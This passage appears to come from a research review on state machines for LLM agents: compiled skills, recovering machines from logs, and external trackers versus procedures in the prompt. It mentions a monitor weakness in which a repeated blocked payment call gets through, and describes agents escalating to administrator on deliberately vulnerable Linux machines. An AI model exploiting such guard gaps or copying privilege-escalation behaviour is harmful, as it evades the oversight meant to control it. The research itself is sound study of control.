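| Spreadsheets | 45.6 → 75.4 | 22.8 → 47.4 | 33.3 → 38.6 | 56.1 → 71.9 |
| Mathematics | 44.6 → 76.9 | 12.4 → 48.8 | 40.5 → 71.9 | 33.9 → 71.9 |
| Data analysis | 78.4 → 82.4 | 78.4 → 82.4 | 82.4 → 86.3 | 86.3 → 88.2 |
| Long web pages | 7.8 → 21.6 | 7.8 → 19.6 | 23.5 → 23.5 | 17.6 → 23.5 |

The average gain is 16.2 percentage points, but it depends heavily on the mathematics benchmark. The average gain on the other three benchmarks is about 10 points. In data analysis, the gains are one or two tasks out of 51.

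The machine improved on the ReAct loop in 15 of the 16 settings and was best or tied for best among six methods in 11. SkillOpt, which rewrites the skill's text and leaves control to the model, won three of the other five. It beat the machine by 8.8 points on spreadsheets with Qwen3.5-9B and by 5.8 on data analysis with qwen3.6-flash. AFlow, which searches for a workflow, won the remaining two, both with Qwen3.8-27B. On long web pages, it scored 33.3% against the machine's 23.5%. SkillOpt can also be combined with the machine. Compiling SkillOpt's improved text into a machine raised spreadsheet success with qwen3.6-flash from 75.4% to 84.2% and cut the tokens per task from 223,000 to 69,000.

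Without that improved text, token use varied by model and benchmark. On long web pages, the machine used 90% fewer tokens with qwen3.6-flash, because each state read only the variables it needed. With the same model, it used 5% more on spreadsheets and 9% more on mathematics, where it added checking steps. Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-FlashX saved at least 28% on every benchmark, while Qwen3.5-9B used more tokens on three of the four. These figures leave out the tokens used for compiling.

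To test whether the machine helped only by describing the procedure better, WorldBuilder013 and Li turned each compiled machine back into text, with all its instructions, variables and transitions, and gave it to qwen3.6-flash as a prompt. On average, success was 16.8 points lower than when code ran the machine, and the share of runs that met every checkable requirement was 28 points lower. Mathematics dominates this average too, with 33.9% success for the prompt against 76.9% for the machine. On spreadsheets, the prompt alone raised success from 45.6% to 63.2%, more than half of the full gain, and enforcing the procedure in code added the rest.

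The published machine for mathematics has 12 states and 19 transitions. The model analyses the question and picks an option, and a judge state checks once whether the option covers the whole conclusion. Four more states then prepare a command that saves the chosen letter to a file, run the command, read the file back and compare its contents with that letter. Reaching the final state, "verified", therefore shows only that the file contains the chosen letter, which can still be wrong.

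The machine also contains a small fault that anyone can find by following its transitions. When the comparison fails a second time, the model writes another repair command. But the repair counter has reached its limit, so the next guard ends the run with an "unverified" report before the command runs. The automatic checks don't detect this fault because every state is reachable and every loop has a limit.

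#### Stronger models

All four executors were small or cheap models, which tend to need the most help with a procedure. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) included a much stronger executor, Claude Opus 5. Its compiler uses only the skill and its resources, without recorded runs. A model extracts the requirements, a second model call looks for omissions, and the first model arranges the steps in a graph with typed data. Ordinary code then checks the graph and turns it into a program, which has fixed control flow rather than a state table but divides the work in the same way.

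On 11 skills for tasks such as complying with health-privacy rules, agents that read the skill satisfied an average of 26% to 54% of the requirements, depending on the model. With programs that Opus 5 had compiled, all four models reached 100%. The design partly guaranteed that result, since the compiler had put 84% of the mandatory requirements into the program's structure, where the model couldn't skip them.

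The results are more informative on SkillsBench, a separate benchmark that checks whether the finished work is correct. The share of checks passed rose by about 35 points for the two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, by 20.8 for Opus 5 and by only 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Opus 5 gained from a program it had compiled itself, so the benefit can't have come only from a stronger model helping a weaker one.

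### How accurately models turn text into machines

A run can succeed without reaching a faulty transition, so success on a task doesn't show whether the machine matches the procedure. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) compares generated machines directly with experts' solutions. It tests GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on eight exercises from a university course. The exercises include a printer, a dishwasher and a chess clock, with 6 to 17 states each.

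The scores are F1, where a perfect machine gets 1. F1 combines the share of generated elements that are correct with the share of the experts' elements that the model found.

| Element | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Transitions | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Guards | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Actions on transitions | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Parallel regions | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| All elements | 0.70 | 0.54 |

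The models were good at identifying states but much worse at specifying exactly when the machine should change state and what it should do. They omitted elements more often than they invented them. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice, because a diagram with all the right states looks finished even if the guard comparing two order numbers is missing.

The grading was strict, however. If a transition was attached to a wrong state, the transition, its guard and its action all counted as wrong, so one mistake could lose several points. Two different machines can also describe the same behaviour. With only eight exercises, the exact scores matter less than the gap between the scores for states and guards.

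Splitting the work into steps didn't always help. When GPT-4o drafted a complete machine and then revised it one kind of element at a time, its overall score rose from 0.54 to 0.66. The same method lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.70 to 0.63.

Newer models still have trouble with the last step, turning a design into code. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models on 80 state machines from real software for devices such as drones and 3D printers. The machines had about eight states and 14 transitions on average. The models did reasonably well at turning a description into a diagram, but were clearly weaker at turning a description or a diagram into code.

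Both halves of this result should be read with some caution. A model wrote the descriptions from the finished code, so they may be more complete than a real shop's refund policy. The code score measures similarity to the original program, so working code with a different structure loses points.

### Adding states during a run

All these methods finish the machine before the agent starts work. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) let the machine grow during a run. They adapted an experiment from child psychology in which a device lights up when certain objects are on it. The agent has to find out which of five objects matter, and whether any one of those is enough or all must be present. In the main version, the rule changes after the device has lit up a few times, and the agent isn't told.

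The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, follows a machine with four states: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify. None of these states covers the possibility of the rule changing, so four monitors watch the run. After at least ten steps, one monitor has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the evidence suggests that a reliable rule has stopped working. If the score is 6 or higher and no other monitor scores clearly better, the program adds a fifth state with instructions for investigating the change, connects it to the existing states and notifies the agent.

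In the hardest test, with 50 runs per agent, many runs ended too early. The agent triggered the change with its last successful test and then submitted the old rule before seeing any evidence of the new one. Alderete and colleagues counted these runs separately and measured reasoning only in runs where the device lit up again after the change.

| Agent | Submitted too early | Correct after seeing the new rule | Correct overall |
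|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 14% | 73.3% | 70% |
| Four fixed states | 28% | 93.9% | 68% |
| Four states and monitors | 6% | 95.3% | 90% |

The overall figures include runs that ended before the rule changed, all of which were correct. The fixed machine made the agent more systematic, so it found the new rule more often once it had noticed the change. But it also led the agent to trigger the change more often and then stop. The monitors fixed this problem but barely affected how often the agent found the new rule after noticing the change.

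The new state itself may not have made the difference, because the agent also received a message that the rule appeared to have changed, and no version of the experiment gave it the message without the state. In two other versions of the task, the monitors brought no reliable benefit. When the device worked only 70% of the time, the agent with monitors was right in 73.3% of runs and the other two agents in 76.7%. When the order of the objects mattered, the agent with monitors was right in 30% of runs and the agent without a machine in 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full system cost 30% to 50% more than the plain agent.

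More importantly, people wrote all four monitors and the states they add, so the machine can grow only in ways its designers anticipated. A developer who thinks of bank disputes could write a monitor for them in the refund agent, which would keep the normal machine small, but could just as well add the event to the table.

Changing the machine during a run also invalidates earlier checks. A new state with a transition to Refund could create a path that bypasses the supervisor, so the program would have to repeat the reachability search before using the changed machine.

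### What is left for people

Language models can now write the first draft of a state machine cheaply, and the drafting model doesn't have to be the most expensive one. When Claude Sonnet 5 at a low effort setting compiled the skills instead of Fable 5.1, qwen3.6-flash's success rate was only 2 to 4 points lower, and it was still higher than with the skill in a ReAct loop on all four benchmarks.

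Covering unusual cases remains difficult. WorldBuilder013 and Li report that only 2 of 280 test runs fell back to having the model interpret the whole skill. That is encouraging, but the test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the development runs. A shop's rarest cases may appear in neither its written policy nor its recorded runs. In those cases, a compiled machine will usually take a default transition, as a hand-written one would, and the run can look normal in the log.

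Someone also has to confirm that the machine matches the meaning of the document. Dantanarayana and colleagues point out that a program can pass all of their compiler's checks even though the compiler misread the skill. When Huang and colleagues had a model produce diagrams and requirements for their benchmark, two people had to review them and correct inconsistencies and missing boundary conditions.

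None of these studies measured how long such a review takes or how many faults it finds. The compiled machines had at most 17 states and 35 transitions, so a person can read one in full. For the refund agent, the list of rules with their quotations would be a good place to start, because if "get approval before paying" is missing from that list, the later checks are unlikely to detect the omission.

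## Recovering a machine from recorded runs

Many agents have never had a state machine or even a written procedure, but their developers have kept the logs. Suppose the shop's refund agent is a ReAct loop that has served customers for a year. A program could try to work out from its traces alone which state machine would describe it. HEXIS also uses recorded runs, but it fits them into a machine it has already drafted from a skill document.

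### Why traces alone leave the machine open

Traces record only what an agent did, so they can't rule out behavior that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the logs contain runs with one, two and three failed searches before a handoff. A machine that allows at most three searches fits all of these runs, but so does one that searches as often as a customer asks, if no customer has yet asked a fourth time.

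Collecting more traces doesn't solve this. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every machine from positive examples alone, meaning runs that occurred. Let $L_n$ be the machine that allows up to $n$ searches and $L_\infty$ the one that allows any number. Suppose a method eventually finds the right machine in every case. If we give it runs from $L_1$ until it settles on $L_1$, then add runs with two searches until it settles on $L_2$, and so on, it must keep changing its answer, because otherwise it would be wrong about one of the limits. But the whole sequence is also a valid record of an agent with no limit, so the method never settles on $L_\infty$ and fails to identify that machine.

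This result does not apply if the learner also sees forbidden runs, or if it considers only a small family of machines from the start. Otherwise it has to guess how far to generalise. Most methods start from a tree with one branch for every distinct run, which accepts exactly the recorded runs. They then merge states, and each merge makes the machine smaller and lets it accept more unrecorded runs.

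*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports both extremes among several learning algorithms tried on 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. The paper measures replay fitness, the fraction of a run's steps for which the machine has a transition, averaged over runs that the algorithm hadn't seen.

| Algorithm | States | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 59,510 | 0.646 |
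| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| Merging by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

RPNI and EDSM normally rely on forbidden runs to decide which states to keep apart. Without them, RPNI hit its two-minute limit with a machine that was little more than the original tree. EDSM merged everything into one state that accepts any sequence, so its machine is useless despite having the best score in the table. High replay fitness is therefore informative only if the machine also rejects the runs it should.

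### Merging by last activity

The method that Cho and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Turn each message into an activity. If the message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise it is an action label or command, or failing that, the sender and type of the message.
2. Build the tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they begin the same way.
3. Merge all states that the same activity leads into.
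4. Delete every transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only one out of its state.

Take the run *user, search, edit, search, execute*. Its tree is a chain of six states, the start and one after each activity. A search leads into two of them, the second state after the start and the fourth. Merging these two leaves five states (start, user, search, edit and execute) and five transitions:

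- start → user
- user → search
- search → edit
- edit → search
- search → execute

Search and edit now form a loop. The machine accepts the original run, but also *user, search, execute* and runs with any number of edits. (If this were the only run in the logs, the fourth step would delete at least one of the arrows out of search, so assume that many runs look like it.)

Each state means "the last activity was this one", so the number of states is always the number of activities plus one. Across twelve public datasets, which include coding, web browsing and customer service, the machines had 7 to 43 states because the logs had 6 to 42 activities. Their small size is a result of the method, not a discovery about agents. The method does get around Gold's theorem, because a fixed list of activities allows only finitely many machines of this kind. Cho and colleagues look for the machine that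 contains every pair of consecutive activities the agent can produce, and don't claim to find the process that really produced the runs.

They also calculate how many runs that takes. If a transition appears in a run with probability at least $p$, then $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$. With $r$ transitions, the probability of missing any of them is at most $r e^{-pN}$. To keep this below $\delta$, we need

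$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}.$$

SWE-agent's machine has 51 transitions. With $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $100 \ln(1020) \approx 693$ runs.

The proof leaves out the fourth step, which discards transitions that occurred only once. If every transition must appear in at least two runs, a similar calculation gives about 920 runs. For rarer transitions that occur in one run in a thousand, the original formula gives about 6,900 runs, and a refund payment that fails halfway may well be that rare.

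### What the machine forgets

Replay fitness on new runs was at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets, partly because the machine has almost no memory. In many of these logs, every tool result counts as the same activity, whichever tool it came from. In SWE-agent's machine, the state for incoming text accounts for half of all visits. The machine returns to this state after nearly every command, and almost any command may follow from it.

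Suppose every paid run in the refund agent's logs ends with *check eligibility, result, ask supervisor, result, pay*. The recovered machine has an arrow from *result* to *pay*, so it also accepts *check eligibility, result, pay*. It would let the agent pay without approval, which never happened in the logs. Recording *approved* and *rejected* as separate activities would prevent this, but the machine still couldn't count three failed searches.

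Cho and colleagues shuffled real runs and found that their machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled versions. The machines therefore capture something about order, but much of it may be just that calls and results alternate. Ten calls and ten results can be arranged in 184,756 ways, and only one puts a result directly after every call. A machine that encoded only this rule would also reject nearly all shuffled runs.

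Small changes are harder to detect. The machines detected at least 90% of swaps between neighbouring steps, but only 61% of telecom support runs with a single missing step. Among the three customer-service datasets, missing steps were the hardest change to detect in telecom, and about as hard to detect as replaced steps in airline and retail. A skipped step is also the most worrying kind of error for a refund agent.

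The machine's short memory also makes its predictions worse. Its top prediction for SWE-agent's next activity was correct 65.7% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a small neural network that could use up to 50 previous steps. For telecom support, the figures were 61.8% and 81.2%.

In contrast, *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) found almost no benefit from a longer memory. Its system sorts the steps of recorded runs into groups of similar behaviour and treats each run as a path through these groups. Dar applied it to 10,515 runs in which four models judged whether warnings from a security scanner were real. With 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code or looking for protections, knowing the current behaviour cut the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Also knowing the previous behaviour removed at most another 0.02 bits.

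The two findings can be reconciled because the runs were recorded differently. Dar's steps combine the model's reasoning with its tool call and store the result separately, so the current step always contains a decision. In SWE-agent's logs, the latest activity often records only that a result has arrived, and finding the command requires looking back two activities. Including the second activity reduced the uncertainty in those logs from 1.06 to 0.80 bits.

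An average over all steps can also hide an important dependence. Whether the supervisor has approved affects only a few steps in each refund run, including the payment, so omitting it from the machine's state would barely change the average.

### Predicting failures and stopping runs early

Replay fitness doesn't distinguish runs that fail from runs that succeed, so Cho and colleagues used the machine to organise other measurements. For each state, they recorded how often a run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. They added measures of how unusual the run's transitions were and trained a classifier on all these measurements.

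They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the eight real datasets with usable labels, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 for desktop tasks to 0.94 for telecom support. Not all of this performance comes from the machine. In a comparison on SWE-agent with a simpler classifier, counts and statistics of the activities alone gave 0.793, and the measurements by state gave 0.813.

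The early-stopping monitor had a slightly lower F1 score than flagging every run would have. It used two rules, based on how much a run cycles through the same states and how few different states it visits, and flagged SWE-agent runs after 32% of their length on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.904. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, flagging all of them would have given 0.914. The published figures imply that the monitor would have stopped about five out of six runs that went on to succeed.

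A much stricter threshold on cycling alone raised no false alarms in the test and caught 11.3% of the failures. That seems a more sensible use, since it stops some failing runs without stopping successful ones.

### How much depends on the model

Cho and colleagues argue that an agent's tools and tasks shape its machine more than the language model does. Their main evidence comes from τ²-bench, where four models handled the same customer-service tasks. One machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000.

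This result is nearly guaranteed, because the machine contains the transitions of all four models. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. In that test, average fitness was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so 1% to 4% of the steps had no matching transition. The models' transitions clearly overlap a great deal. But the machine's short memory makes a high score easy to reach, and the score doesn't measure how often each model takes each transition.

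Dar's data support the part of the claim about tasks. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in each run, using a similarity score where 1 means the same mix. Runs by two models on the same warning had a similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.29 for runs by one model on two warnings and 0.23 for unrelated runs. All four models used the same tools, so this comparison can't show the effect of the tools.

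The models still behaved differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 often consulted a tool containing known vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, while the two Gemini models rarely did.

Models can behave very differently even in the same agent program. In *AUTOSPEC*, Li and Wang (2026) asked eight agents to prove that 159 programs were correct. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic state machine whose states have to be inferred, to the agents' tool calls. Four of the models ran in Claude Code. The reading phase took up 16% of the calls by Claude Opus 5.5, 26% by Opus 4.5, 48% by Kimi K3 and 53% by GLM 5.3. When Opus 5.5 left the reading phase, it moved to drafting 97% of the time, compared with 43% for GLM 5.3.

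So tools and tasks seem to largely determine which steps can follow which, while the model strongly affects how often each transition occurs. A machine without probabilities shows only which transitions are possible. If the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, the old machine will probably replay the new runs almost perfectly, even if the agent behaves quite differently.

### Finding hidden states

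A better learner would assign two moments to different states if what follows them differs, even when the last activity was the same. This idea defines the classes of histories that determine how many states a behaviour needs. Alergia applies it statistically, merging two states unless what happens next differs clearly in the logs. In the refund agent, it could separate a reply before approval from a reply after it, because only the second leads to a payment.

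*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies Alergia to an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The data are 20 recorded runs on each of 12 machines, with up to 20 turns per run. A language model proposes categories for the commands and their outputs, merges categories with the same meaning, and then assigns each step to one of them. Alergia learns a probabilistic state machine from the categorized runs.

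Such a machine can show patterns across runs that a single trace can't. In one simple scenario, the agent found that it could run any command as administrator. The learned machine shows that the agent used this permission immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring.

The learned machines are hard to read in full. Two of them had 57 and 41 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most likely transitions and merged loops into single states, which partly hid a step important for success.

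They also had little data for so many states. Twenty runs of 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven for each of 57 states, which is enough to detect only large differences in what follows a state. Cho and colleagues found a similar problem on telecom support. Alergia produced 75 states instead of 43, which left fewer observations for each, and the AUROC for predicting failures fell from 0.915 to 0.752 with the same classifier.

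Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then came close to letting a recovered machine control an agent. A program followed the progress of a weaker model, Ministral 14B, through the learned machine and suggested one command at each turn. The model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help and in 23 of 60 with these suggestions. It succeeded 13 times with a guide that a stronger model wrote from the same learned machines. The program kept track of the weaker model's place in longer plans, which the model tended to lose.

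This is a real gain, but the tests used the same 12 Linux machines as the recorded runs, so the program could lead the model towards solutions already found in those runs. The program also had data on which runs had succeeded, so it could recommend paths from those.

### When a learned machine has to act

The results are much worse when a learned machine has to replace the original under new conditions. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) studied the industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. These controllers read their inputs and set their outputs in short cycles, ten times a second in the experiments. Chang and Khan recorded 4,000 cycles for each of 47 control programs and gave the recordings to EDSM. This time the algorithm didn't merge everything into one state, because the recordings showed which output belonged to each input, and it can't merge states with conflicting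 outputs.

They also had Claude write a program from a summary of each recording, with up to three checks against the data. The table shows the share of cycles in which every output was correct.

| Test | Learned state machine | Program by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The original recording | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| New random inputs | 0.397 | 0.941 |
| Inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour | 0.336 | 0.832 |

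A plain state machine tracks time by moving through states, so a three-second wait takes 30 states, and one of the learned machines had 5,512. A learned machine also can't represent a delay that never occurred in the recording. Claude could instead write a single timer with a duration, just as an extended state machine uses a variable in place of extra states.

A second recording, made to trigger rare behaviour, raised the EDSM-learned machine's agreement on further such inputs only from 0.34 to 0.44. The extra recording raised Claude's score from 0.80 to 0.98 on the 31 programs it hadn't fully recovered. Chang and Khan point out that they used the textbook version of EDSM, not a learner designed for timers, so better automata learners might do well here.

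Most of the errors in Claude's programs, by contrast, were in branches that the recording had never reached. For example, the agreement of the pulse generator program fell from 1.00 to 0.13 when it received the special inputs. A shop could look for such branches in its refund agent by having simulated customers correct an order number or ask for a person in the middle of a payment, with a payment system that moves no real money.

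### From describing an agent to controlling it

Blocking every step that the recovered machine doesn't contain would stop some strange behaviour, but it would also turn the agent's past habits into rules. If the refund agent has often skipped the eligibility check for cheap orders, the machine will contain that shortcut. If no payment has failed in the logs, the machine will have no transition for checking whether a payment went through, and the block would prevent the right response to a failed one.

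It might not prevent many failures either. On τ²-bench, Cho and colleagues built one machine from successful runs and another from failed ones, and the two had the same structure. At this level of detail, the failed runs contained no forbidden transition that a controller could have blocked. Dar also found that pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a security warning had investigated it almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but only one called the code vulnerable.

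The recovered machines also don't show when a task is finished. In Cho and colleagues' machines, a run can end in any state, so a run that stops just before the refund still replays perfectly.

To choose good steps, a controller needs to know at least which runs ended well and what the shop's rules are. The agent may not have been following those rules, and the recovered machine is a good place to look for differences. A developer can delete Check eligibility from it and search for a path that still reaches a payment, just as with a hand-written machine. If the search finds one, the developer can check the traces to see whether the agent took that path or the merging created it.

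## Choosing between a state machine and a procedure in the prompt

A developer could put the refund agent's table in the prompt and rely on the model to track the current state, or have outside code track it. The prompt is quicker to write and keeps the whole procedure in the model's context at every turn, but only outside code can guarantee the order of the steps.

Researchers disagree about which design works better, and experiments have supported both. *LLM-as-Code* argues that when a model runs loops and branches itself, the failures are structural, so a more capable model would not fix them. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues argue that today's best models no longer need outside control to follow a defined procedure.

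### Where the prompt won

Dennis and colleagues wrote three procedures as graphs: booking a trip, solving problems with Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed each procedure in two designs. In the first, its prompt contained the entire graph as numbered steps, which took about 4,000 tokens for the insurance claim. In the second, LangGraph kept track of the current node, and the prompt contained only that node's instruction. Another copy of Claude played the customer in 200 conversations for each combination of design and procedure.

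A third copy of Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less for completing the procedure. The table gives the prompt's result first and LangGraph's second.

| Procedure | Nodes | Failed conversations | Model calls | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 14 | 11.5% / 24% | 8.7 / 10.8 | $0.103 / $0.077 |
| Zoom | 14 | 0.5% / 9% | 6.9 / 9.4 | $0.076 / $0.054 |
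| Insurance | 55 | 5% / 17% | 10.0 / 17.3 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

The prompt design cost more because the program sent the whole procedure again with every call. For insurance, the extra 4.9 cents per conversation avoided 12 failures in every 100 conversations, which works out to about 41 cents per avoided failure. A shop would probably pay a person much more than that to sort out a failed case.

#### How the orchestrator worked

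The LangGraph version is a weak kind of state machine. At each branching point, the program made an extra model call to pick the next node based on the conversation. It stored the conversation, the current node and some measurements, but no variables for facts such as the type of claim, so it had no guards that code could test. The procedures also involved no tools, so there were no return codes to rely on.

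The number of turns and calls suggests that an insurance conversation included roughly four of these routing decisions. If each went wrong 3% of the time, about 11% of conversations would contain a mistake ($1 - 0.97^4 \approx 0.115$), which is close to the 12-point gap. Fairly accurate routing could therefore still produce failures on this scale, though this is a rough estimate.

The published insurance example fits this explanation. The orchestrator sent the agent to a node about coverage, where it asked again for details the customer had already given, and the claim was never settled. The other two examples are less convincing. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for losing the information that a travel budget was per person, but in the excerpt the customer mentions this only when correcting the agent. In the Zoom example, the scenario listed the symptoms and the simulated customer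 seems to have improvised the cause. The agent with the full prompt suggested checking the browser's microphone permission, which solved the problem. The LangGraph agent suggested the same check, but its customer replied that the browser already had permission. Chance differences like this should even out over 200 conversations, so they don't undermine the averages.

#### How the judge scored

The quality scores are less reliable than the gap in failures. Claude, the judge, was told that a 5 should be rare, yet it gave a 5 for naturalness to all 400 travel and Zoom conversations from the prompt design. When Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations, the prompt's lead in naturalness almost disappeared. Its lead in completing the procedure, using information accurately and staying consistent remained statistically significant in all three domains, although the gap in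 completion for insurance shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17. Dennis and colleagues don't report failure rates based on GPT-4.1's scores.

Both judges used a rubric based on whether the agent moved through the stages to a clear end. A refund agent that skipped the eligibility check but paid the right customer and ended the conversation politely could still score very well.

Dennis and colleagues limit their claim to strong models and conversational procedures, and say workflows with tools may benefit from orchestration. Most of them work at the company i14. They also have a companion paper about training procedures into a small model, an approach that also competes with LangGraph.

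### Where outside tracking won

Balaji and colleagues got the opposite result in the customer-support comparison described earlier, which uses their benchmark JourneyBench. With their state machine, smaller models even outscored larger ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649 with the machine, while GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the full procedure in its prompt. Switching from the prompt to the machine raised the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, another small model, from 0.253 to 0.578 and that of Llama 3.3 from 0.252 to 0.330. Unlike the two GPT models, Haiku improved even when every tool worked and the customer supplied all the information needed.

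The benchmark suits a machine like this, in which code makes every transition. Its procedures contain no loops, so the agent never has to return to an earlier step. A run also needs fewer correct calls when a tool fails early, which is probably why GPT-4o-mini scored higher with the machine when a tool failed (0.816) than when everything worked (0.718). Balaji and colleagues all work at Observe.AI, which uses the winning design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day.

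#### A tracker beside the agent

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, kept the agent's ordinary ReAct loop and tracked its progress from outside. Their system works as follows:

1. Before the agent serves any customers, a model turns the company's policy into a graph. A program checks the graph, and people compare it with the policy.
2. Whenever the customer writes, a second model call, the verifier, reads the conversation and the tool results. It starts from the stored position of each open request and follows the graph to the first step that the agent hasn't completed.
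3. Code stores the new position and gives the agent an instruction for that step.
4. If the agent tries to change the customer's records too early, the program removes the call and asks the verifier for a correction.

The program blocks only one such call per customer message, so if an agent immediately repeats the call, the repeated call will succeed. The refund agent could therefore make an unapproved payment on its second attempt.

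Kang and colleagues used the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, where a program checks both the final records and what the agent told the customer. Each agent tried every task four times, and the main measure was the share of tasks it completed correctly all four times. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, this share rose from 0.460 to 0.620 for airline tasks and from 0.193 to 0.614 for telecom. It also rose from 0.596 to 0.614 for retail, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

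They then removed parts of the system to see which ones helped. The next table again gives the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, using 50 airline tasks and subsets of 40 retail and 40 telecom tasks.

| Design | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with the policy in its prompt | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| The same agent with the graph in its prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
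| Outside verifier with the policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Outside verifier with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

The design in the second row is close to the one that worked best for Dennis and colleagues, but here it barely helped in two domains and made results worse in the third. Extra model calls can't explain the whole gain, because the verifier in the third row ran just as often as the one with the graph. Only combining an explicit graph with outside tracking worked well.

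The verifier added about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation. That is about $0.83 per additional success in telecom, where the single-attempt success rate rose from 38.4% to 86.6%, and it would be about $44 in retail, where the rate rose from 80.0% to 80.9%. Kang and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and PolicyGuard, one of the systems they compared it with, was also theirs.

### Why the results differ

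#### Model strength

Stronger models generally gain less from outside tracking. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested this on 13 business procedures with four open models, in 15,475 runs. The model received either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time from a server, which sent the next step once the model reported finishing the current one. The text was the same in both designs. When given one step at a time, the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, answered correctly more often by 2.3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The three larger models answered correctly less often, by 2.5 to 4.7 points.

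Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.72 to 0.78 with the tracker, a smaller gain than GPT 5.4's. The large gain from running HEXIS's state machine in code instead of describing it in the prompt was also measured on a small model.

But model strength can't be the whole explanation. GPT 5.4 still tripled its score on telecom tasks, even though it came out about five months after the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version that Dennis and colleagues used. Newer models have since replaced both, so a developer choosing today can't rely on either experiment for the answer.

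#### What counts as success

Schabert and Peters's results also depend on how correct answers are counted. When they counted only those from runs in which the model had called at least half of the tools it was expected to need, Ministral's gain grew from 2.3 points to 6.5, and DeepSeek V3.2's loss of 2.5 points became a negligible gain of 0.4. In one domain, checking the identity of business customers, 31% to 49% of the correct answers under the prompt design came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. With single steps, this share fell to between 0% and 8%.

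But calling half of the expected tools is a low bar. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often with single steps than with the full prompt. They note that the benchmark doesn't list exactly which tools each task needs, so the stricter figures are uncertain too.

Kang and colleagues found the same problem with a stricter test. Two of them wrote rules for the order of steps in the telecom tasks, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it. Among runs that ended with the right result, only 35.4% of the ordinary agent's runs had followed every applicable rule, compared with 63.4% with the tracker.

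Two shops could therefore look at the same runs and choose differently. A shop that only cares whether the right customers get their money might prefer the procedure in the prompt, while one that must show an auditor that someone approved each refund might prefer the state machine.

#### The procedure

The number of rules about the order of steps seems to matter more than the number of steps. Dennis and colleagues found about the same gap with 55 nodes as with 14. Kang and colleagues' tracker helped most in the telecom domain, where they classed 54% of the policy's requirements as parts of an ordered workflow, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains.

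Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their purchasing project. When Qwen3-235B had only the conversation to work from, reasoning brought its success rate to 0.80 with ten steps. With 15 steps and more dependencies between them, its success rate was 0.63, and blocking forbidden steps raised it to 0.93.

Tracking state outside the model can also hurt performance if the agent needs to see later steps. In Schabert and Peters's tests, two branching procedures, one for classifying videos and the other for detecting abuse of a referral scheme, lost an average of 21.6 and 14.0 points across the four models. The server left the choice of branch to the model, so the model had to work through a decision tree while seeing only part of the procedure.

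In another test by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had to recognise from free text when an intended action was due. Qwen3-235B did best when shown the record (0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the two stronger forms of control). With a smaller model, another model call judged whether actions were due. Blocking those it judged not due lowered success from 0.63 to 0.55, because most of the blocked actions were correct.

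#### The implementation

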